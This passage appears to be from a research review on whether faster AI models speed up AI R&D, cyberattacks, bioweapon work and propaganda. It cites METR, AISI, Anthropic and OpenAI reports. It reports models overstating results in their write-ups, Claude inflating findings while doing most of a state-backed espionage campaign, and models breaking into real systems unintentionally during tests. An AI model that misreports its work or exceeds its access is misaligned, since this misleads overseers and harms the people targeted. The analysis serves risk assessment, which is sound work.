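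One year is also a short time to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger class than its earlier Opus models, and larger models usually score higher whether humans or AI wrote the code. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with Claude's help and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well, while a jump alone does not. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still have believed in a single jump, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

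### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR tentatively attributes most of the speedup, perhaps 80%, to AI. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the company's progress to speed up. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but that AI accounts for most of the extra speed now. Anthropic redacted METR's reasoning, so the 80% estimate is much harder to assess than the 1.9 figure.

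In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed another explanation, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. This training uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem at length before answering. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, its models started improving about twice as fast. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by about the same factor.

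Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. For each of the three, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. A one-off change in training methods can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one METR found.

If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new, steady rate, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising. The trend line since late 2025 looks roughly straight to nostalgebraist, which fits the first explanation. However, the line is based on few models, and METR had evidence nostalgebraist lacked about the current causes.

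Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has made researchers more productive but thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to it. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but Tadepalli focuses on computing power for research. Once researchers can test more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them on. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

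Greenblatt's exponents give a rough way to separate the contribution of labour from that of computing power. If labour and research computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%. Whether the rest also counts as AI's contribution is partly a matter of definition, since on Tadepalli's account the company bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful. But the distinction matters for estimating what AI could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

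Figures on Anthropic's computing power would help settle this. METR had planned to check how the company divided it between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate computing power and how much of their research AI performs. It also gives Anthropic's own figures for a single point in time. Regular figures of this kind would show whether computing power for research had grown as fast as Tadepalli supposes.

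Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also works backward from METR's figure to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. A company's models improve partly because it trains them with more computing power and partly because its researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. To double the total from two to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers are finding better methods two to three times as fast as before.

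Research requires chips for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes a four- to ninefold uplift in researchers' productivity (two squared to three squared). Better methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes a larger uplift. Cotra estimates that it takes about ten, meaning that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which she stresses is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve.

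This is far above Kwa's 2.5, even though both start from figures about Anthropic. Some of the difference comes from timing, since Kwa used code from the spring and Cotra an assessment from October. Kwa also counted only AI's help with coding. The rest comes mainly from their different assumptions about what has doubled. Kwa's conversion treats all progress as the product of researchers and chips for experiments, so a speed-up of 1.9 needs an uplift of only about 3.2. Cotra assumes that part of the progress comes from bigger training runs, which researchers' productivity doesn't affect, so better methods have to compensate.

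A tenfold uplift would be astonishing, and the staff reports are weak evidence for it because people have estimated their own gains badly before. Someone who finds it implausible has a good reason to credit AI with less than 80% of the faster progress. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that they should then conclude that progress has become easier to make, as it did when companies began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

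### What Anthropic has said about its own speed

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report and judged that its conclusion was not adequately supported. For example, METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

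The public version of the August report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

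The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to Cotra's description of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

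Anthropic's public position then changed quickly. In September it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. In early November, in the filing US companies must make before selling shares to the public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had read the same evidence as showing that Anthropic was already past the threshold.

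Outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa and Tadepalli both use, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### Evidence of a smaller effect

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company put this down to more computing power and more investment in its organisation.

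AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code at the time, as it was at Anthropic. But about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Two companies can therefore hand most of their coding to AI and report very different effects on their research, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed-up.

The contrast with Anthropic may be real, which would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up on something its competitors already had. But Google DeepMind was reporting on itself with its own index, and its position may be changing too. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports on an interview published on 29 November in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors,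 a major factor in the company's recent gains. People at Google DeepMind could be getting that help without any bend yet appearing in its index.

Tests of whole research projects also show what AI can't yet do alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised, which the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

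Claude Fable 5's 2% is far below the 97% that a team of Claude agents scored six months earlier in Anthropic's weak-supervision project, but Epoch AI set a higher standard. It compared the models it tested with a method that human researchers had already made work, whereas Anthropic's agents were raising a score that people had defined, on small models.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had answered the questions judged the results and rejected both. The agents failed at the research rather than the coding, though two questions are a very small sample and the study dates from July.

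METR found much the same division of labour inside Anthropic. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers there described "signs of life". Even with those limits, AI could speed up research a lot as long as people remain involved. A researcher with a good idea works much faster if a model does the coding and the idea is tested in a day instead of a week, even if the model would never have come up with it.

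## Do faster models favour attackers or defenders in computer security?

AI research still depends on people for good ideas, whereas much of computer security is a search for other people's mistakes. A model can often check within minutes whether it has found one. Attackers and defenders do a lot of the same searching, so faster models help both. Which side gains more depends mainly on what happens after a model finds a mistake.

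### Why security suits the throughput argument

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for example to read private files. Large programs have millions of lines of code, and a thousand copies of a model can each search a different part at the same time.

An attacker may also need only one success. If an attack has a 1% chance of working against any given organisation, an attacker who tries 100 organisations has a 63% chance of getting into at least one. With 500 organisations, the chance is 99%. The formula for repeated attempts probably fits this case better than it fits copies of a model working on one task, because the organisations have different weaknesses.

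A criminal who doesn't care which company pays benefits fully from this, but a spy who wants one ministry's files benefits much less. Failed attacks can also alert the victim, whereas failed attempts at a proof have no comparable drawback.

Direct comparisons of speed between models and human experts are rare. One comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's tasks in 10 minutes 22 seconds, and that AISI thought a human expert could need about 12 hours. The model was about 70 times faster than that estimate, but this is only one task, and one that the model solved. On the hardest set of tasks, it succeeded 71% of the time on average.

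AISI also measures time horizons for security tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### Reported flaws have multiplied

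Each publicly listed vulnerability receives a CVE number, which gives us a long record for comparison. The table shows the counts behind the sharp acceleration METR reported in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, with the 2026 figures also given as a yearly rate.

| Software | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data over the internet) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 (42%) |
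| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 (46%), perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 (11%) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 (1.3%) |
| US National Vulnerability Database | Full-year total | Same total by early August | 1.7 times | A small share of the rise |

The counts of CVEs credited to AI could be too high or too low. For cURL, 14 of the 15 credits are based on the finder working for an AI-security company, not on any stated method. Firefox's 37 is almost certainly too low. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release while testing Mythos Preview. One CVE number can cover several fixes, which may explain part of the difference. Microsoft credits AI with hardly any of its CVEs, yet in July it told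 customers to expect more as AI helps defenders find problems. Some of the rise may also come from companies spending more on conventional searches because they fear AI, as METR suggests.

A rise in the number of flaws matters less if the extra ones are minor. METR found that the more serious categories had also grown, though generally more slowly. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI in 2026 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. But the low-severity share of all cURL flaws fell from 7 of 9 in 2025 to 22 of 36 in 2026. The number rated above low rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in six months of 2026, and only three of those 14 were credited to AI. These counts are too small to settle much, but they don't suggest that all the extra flaws are minor.

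### Attackers have used few of the new flaws so far

A known exploited vulnerability is a listed flaw that attackers are known to have used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of these. In August, the list was on course to grow by somewhat more than in 2025, but by much less than the number of CVEs. VulnCheck, a company that keeps a broader list, counted 10% more in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. CVEs rose by 45% over the same period, so the number of exploited flaws per CVE fell by about a quarter.

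The simplest explanation is a time lag. VulnCheck points out that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so flaws disclosed in early 2026 could still be added to its list.

Defenders may also have found the flaws before attackers did. Microsoft publishes a CVE when it releases the fix, so more CVEs also mean more fixes. If a company finds a flaw in its own product and most customers install the fix promptly, few customers remain vulnerable. The slower growth in serious flaws would also limit the number of victims, since attackers have less use for minor ones.

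Alternatively, attackers may have been unable to use more flaws, or may not have needed them. A gang that already has more working ways in than its staff can exploit gains nothing from another thousand. It would gain more from a model that let it attack more organisations through flaws it already knew. That would hardly change the lists, because they count flaws rather than victims.

Something like this seems to have happened in the autumn. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September there was still no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of repairs. On 3 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the developers of Linux had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its kernel, the core of the operating system, in one month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks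 in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attacks had affected organisations in several sectors and that none of the weaknesses was new. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, but the attackers had gained no new abilities.

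This makes it less likely that defenders had simply beaten attackers. Defenders may have found the new flaws first while attackers targeted organisations that hadn't fixed old ones. But a rise in attacks that use AI doesn't necessarily mean more attacks overall, because some of these attackers would have attacked anyway, using their old methods.

### Breaking into a test network for $168

Simulations make it easier to measure how much a model can do without a skilled attacker. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

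AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier simulation, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models nevertheless broke into it in every completed run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
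|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, or about 1,300 per second of the median time. Most of these tokens were presumably text that the model reread.

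AISI didn't report how long a person would take on the same network, so these results don't show that the models were faster than people. Each attempt cost $168, so a hundred would cost $16,800, and with enough chips all of them could run in the same few days.

The test conditions helped the models a good deal. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the ones AISI disclosed:

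- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so members of the public would not get the same results.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A setup error gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended.
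- The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old systems that most companies still have.

The missing security team matters most, because fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed in a closely monitored network, and a model that has to avoid attention may need to work more slowly. The last condition could have helped or hindered the model, since users and forgotten systems often let attackers in. AISI also noted that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

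Real products are still harder than the simulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top tier. This was a large improvement on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved between 14% and 17% at the three lower levels.

Models have also got into real systems without anyone intending it. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. Getting into those systems evidently didn't take the skill that Zero Energy required.

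### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest published account of a largely automated attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude for espionage, and it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic reported that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

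Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the practical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

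If reviewing had been the operators' only job, each could have supervised about twenty intrusions at once. But Anthropic put the human share of the total effort at 10% to 20%. If that is roughly right in hours of work, Amdahl's law limits the gain to between five and ten times, however fast the model runs.

The campaign's most quoted figure, Anthropic's statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, was a mistake. The next day, Anthropic corrected it in a note at the end of its summary to thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second". That is still far more than a person could make by hand, but it doesn't measure how much progress the attack made. Anthropic wrote that the same work would have taken a human team "vast amounts of time" but didn't estimate how much.

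Claude also made errors that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings, reporting some passwords that didn't work and describing some public information as secret. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

The group was well resourced but succeeded against only a handful of about 30 targets, which suggests that the pace of requests wasn't what limited it. Still, the evidence comes from one company that could see only activity on its own service, and it concerns a much weaker model than those AISI tested in November 2026. Anthropic took ten days to investigate, banning accounts and notifying victims during that time, so an attack lasting 15 hours would be over long before a similar investigation finished.

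### Repair is the slow part

Defenders now find flaws faster than they can fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software before attackers had a comparable model. Within about a month, the project had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

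Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Its figures up to 22 May 2026 show where a backlog formed.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported | 6,202 |
| People checked | 1,752 |
| People confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| People confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic passed on to maintainers | about 530 |
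| Maintainers patched | 75 |

The stages overlap slightly, because some maintainers asked for reports that nobody had checked. About nine in ten of the model's reports that people did check described real flaws, and more than six in ten described flaws as serious as the model had estimated. If the six-in-ten rate holds for the rest, the 6,202 contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, so a backlog had formed well before the reports reached maintainers.

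Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only bugs already patched, the true figure is longer, because 455 of the 530 serious bugs were still open. For flaws of every severity, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 1,596 reports and 97 fixes, a fix rate of about 6%.

Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the low number of patches. By convention, developers have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic accepts that the overload on maintainers is part of the problem. They were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports, and some asked the company to slow down.

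Companies that repair their own code have done much better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They didn't have to persuade an outside maintainer or go through a disclosure process. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 2,100 were serious, so the comparison with 75 is rough, but it suggests that much of the delay in open-source software comes from the shortage of people and the need to coordinate them. The thousand Linux repairs in a single month also show that a large open-source project could handle many fixes, at least by the autumn.

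Even then, a patch protects only those who install it. The convention allows about 45 days between a patch and the publication of the details because many users are slow to update.

### Who gains, and for how long

The argument that attackers gain starts from the delay in installing repairs. Suppose that, after a flaw becomes public, an organisation takes R days to install a repair and attackers take A days to work out how to use the flaw. If R is larger than A, the organisation is exposed for R − A days.

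As an invented example, if an organisation takes 45 days to install a repair (R) and attackers take 40 days to exploit the flaw (A), the organisation is exposed for 5 days. If models reduce A to one day and R stays the same, it is exposed for 44 days. To get back to 5 days, it would have to install repairs within 6 days, more than seven times faster than before. Attackers can therefore gain a great deal from faster models even if the models find no new flaws.

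Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gives the best explanation of why R is hard to reduce. An attacker knows when an attack has worked, and automated tools do well with a signal that clear. Defenders often have no equivalent, because a quiet week may mean that a change worked or that nobody attacked. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the company it was supposed to protect, while an attacker loses little from a failed attack. A person therefore has to weigh each change and answer for it to the company's board, which has no authority over attackers.

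He concludes that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. That seems right for the large majority of organisations, which run other people's software. It applies less to the companies that write the software. Developers who search a program for flaws before releasing it also have a clear signal, because a test shows whether a flaw is there, and they have no live system to break. In the formula, exposure never begins, because the developers remove the flaw before anyone installs the program.

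The main argument that faster models favour defenders is that developers can search their code before attackers see it, and one repair protects every user, while an attacker has to break into each organisation separately. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview eventually to make software much safer for this reason, but it describes the period before then as risky, because people will find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Anthropic sells these models to defenders, so it has an interest in the optimistic forecast, which makes the warning harder to discount than the optimism.

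Mozilla searched Firefox 148 for vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6. Two versions later, it found more than ten times as many with Mythos Preview. The first search had clearly left flaws behind, and the next model may expose more. To stay ahead, defenders have to search again with each new model and fix what they find before attackers have a comparable one.

How long defenders have to fix flaws depends on the gap between the best closed models and the open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without supervision. AISI found that open models trailed by four to seven months in security tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Four months is longer than the 90-day disclosure period, so a developer who finds a flaw on the first day can usually fix it in time,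 though a volunteer with two hundred reports may not. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, and defenders will have more time if open models take longer to do so.

The head start is also less certain than those figures suggest. The group in the 2025 campaign used Claude, and the NCSC says attackers now run cheap open models and also buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers.

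For now, well-staffed software makers probably have the advantage over people looking for new flaws, while attackers probably have the advantage over organisations that are slow to install repairs. The attacks the NCSC reported in November fit the second case, since they relied on weaknesses that were already known. Britain is trying to speed up repairs with Cyber Shield, a planned system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make such agents safe enough to act alone on live systems, and he advises organisations to start with low-risk jobs such as summarising threat reports for human analysts.

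## Does speed matter when misuse needs a laboratory or an audience?

A cyberattack happens almost entirely inside computers, so a model can do most of the work itself. A biological weapon, however, has to be made in a laboratory, and propaganda has no effect until people see it and believe it. Writing text is a small part of both jobs, and so far there is little sign that writing it faster has led to more harm. The quality of a model's advice and prose seems to matter more than the quantity.

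### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest public trial of whether models help beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks based on producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with misuse filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

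The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is this wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

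There were some signs of a modest benefit. On one core task, growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%. That difference was significant, but one such result among several comparisons could be luck. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but these aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they added after the trial, and estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

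Nobody in the trial was short of tokens. The heaviest user used 1.4 million in eight weeks, which the 72-chip rack in Epoch AI's example could produce in under four seconds. On the cell task, the only one with enough successes to check whether heavier use helped, people who used models more did not do detectably better. On another core task, people with models requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn manual skills better from a demonstration than from text.

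The trial is also out of date. Even GPT-5 was available to participants only in the trial's last two weeks, and models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

### How Anthropic rates newer models

A developer can hardly run an eight-week trial before every release, so the ratings of newer models depend on shorter tests and expert judgement. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

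Anthropic treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, but none so far as having reached CB-2. It has become less sure that its models fall short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September 2026 it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either.

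In tests of Mythos 5.2, the model helped people produce plans much sooner, but the plans probably wouldn't have worked. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of two research exercises, in which 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. If a working day is eight hours, the participants did 120 hours of work in 16, which is 7.5 times faster. Yet no submission has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and running computations, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

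Most people can't use Mythos 5.2 in this way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

### Would the tests give any warning?

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross CB-2, but he points out that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have counted as crossing it. Each model does a little better than the last, and he expects that someone will eventually find a way around the remaining weaknesses. He isn't convinced that this kind of test would reveal the change in advance.

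A project's chance of success could rise suddenly when its weakest step improves. Suppose a project succeeds only if five things go right. Four of them go right 95% of the time, but the fifth only 5% of the time, so the project succeeds about 4% of the time. Perfecting the first four raises that only to 5%, so years of steady progress on them would barely change the result. Raising the fifth to 90% instead raises the project's chance of success to 73%. Someone who tested only the finished result would have little warning of that jump.

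*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model has reduced particular bottlenecks. That seems better than waiting for a high overall score, but developers would need to know which bottlenecks matter.

Present tests may also not be thorough enough. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's rating of that model but notes that the rating rests largely on the opinions of a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The review found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its conclusion, as it had for some other risks. In one automated test, Anthropic limited the model to a million tokens, worth about $50, while the human participants had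 two to three hours each. The review estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times as many resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can use more tokens, so such a test could miss an ability that depends on throughput.

### Propaganda: large volumes, small audiences

The throughput argument seems to fit propaganda better, because much of the product is text. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, warning of foreign disinformation "at a speed, at a scale that we've never seen before". But a 2024 remark by Ben Nimmo of OpenAI has held up better. When the company published its first report on such campaigns, he said that AI let propagandists produce more but didn't solve their main problem, distribution, as LAist reported.

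OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5, the first it has rated as high-impact, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026).

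| Output | Amount | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Russian fake documents and audio clips | A minority of the operators' work | Fact-checks and official denials in Latin America |
| Russian hoax aimed at schools in Peru | At least one school event | A public reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament |
| Iranian articles by seven fake journalists | Almost 100, including reprints | About a dozen outlets ran them, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but readers seldom commented |
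| Iranian social media comments | Batches in English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies |

The Russian operators also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees, rather than a model, produced most of what it published, apparently without knowing who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). So people did most of the work in the campaign that OpenAI rated highest.

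The Iranian articles didn't require machine speed either. They appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so each fake journalist published about one a month. A single freelancer could have written all of them. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce social media comments in bulk, but those drew the least attention. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

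Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks AI did more than save the Iranians effort. He told NPR that it helped them write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. This gain in quality is probably AI's most important contribution to the operation, but it doesn't explain every placement. One fake journalist posted in a section of the US site Daily Kos where anyone can post and staff don't review posts before publication.

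In August 2026 OpenAI described an elaborate Russian operation, built around a website of copied academic work, that also seems to have reached relatively small audiences. Graphika, a company that tracks online manipulation, found in *Cheap Tricks* that some AI-enabled operations rely on mass-produced, low-quality posts and get very little engagement.

This evidence has gaps. OpenAI sees only what people do on its own service, and a campaign that ran an open model on its own computers could escape notice. Some of the detail comes from the Russian operators' reports to their superiors, and OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they didn't cause. But such boasting would make the campaigns look more effective than they were, so it can't explain why most seem to achieve so little.

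A comparison with invented numbers shows how much distribution matters. If 10,000 comments from fake accounts get five views each, they get 50,000 views. If an outlet shares one article with its 2 million followers and 3% of them see it, the article gets 60,000. A propagandist could match that by posting 2,000 more comments, but only if those also averaged five views each. People have limited time to read, and social media companies remove fake accounts, so the average number of views per comment would probably fall.

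### Reaching people and persuading them

View counts don't show whether a claim influenced anyone. An official denial shows that a claim spread far enough to worry a government, but not how many people believed it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question.

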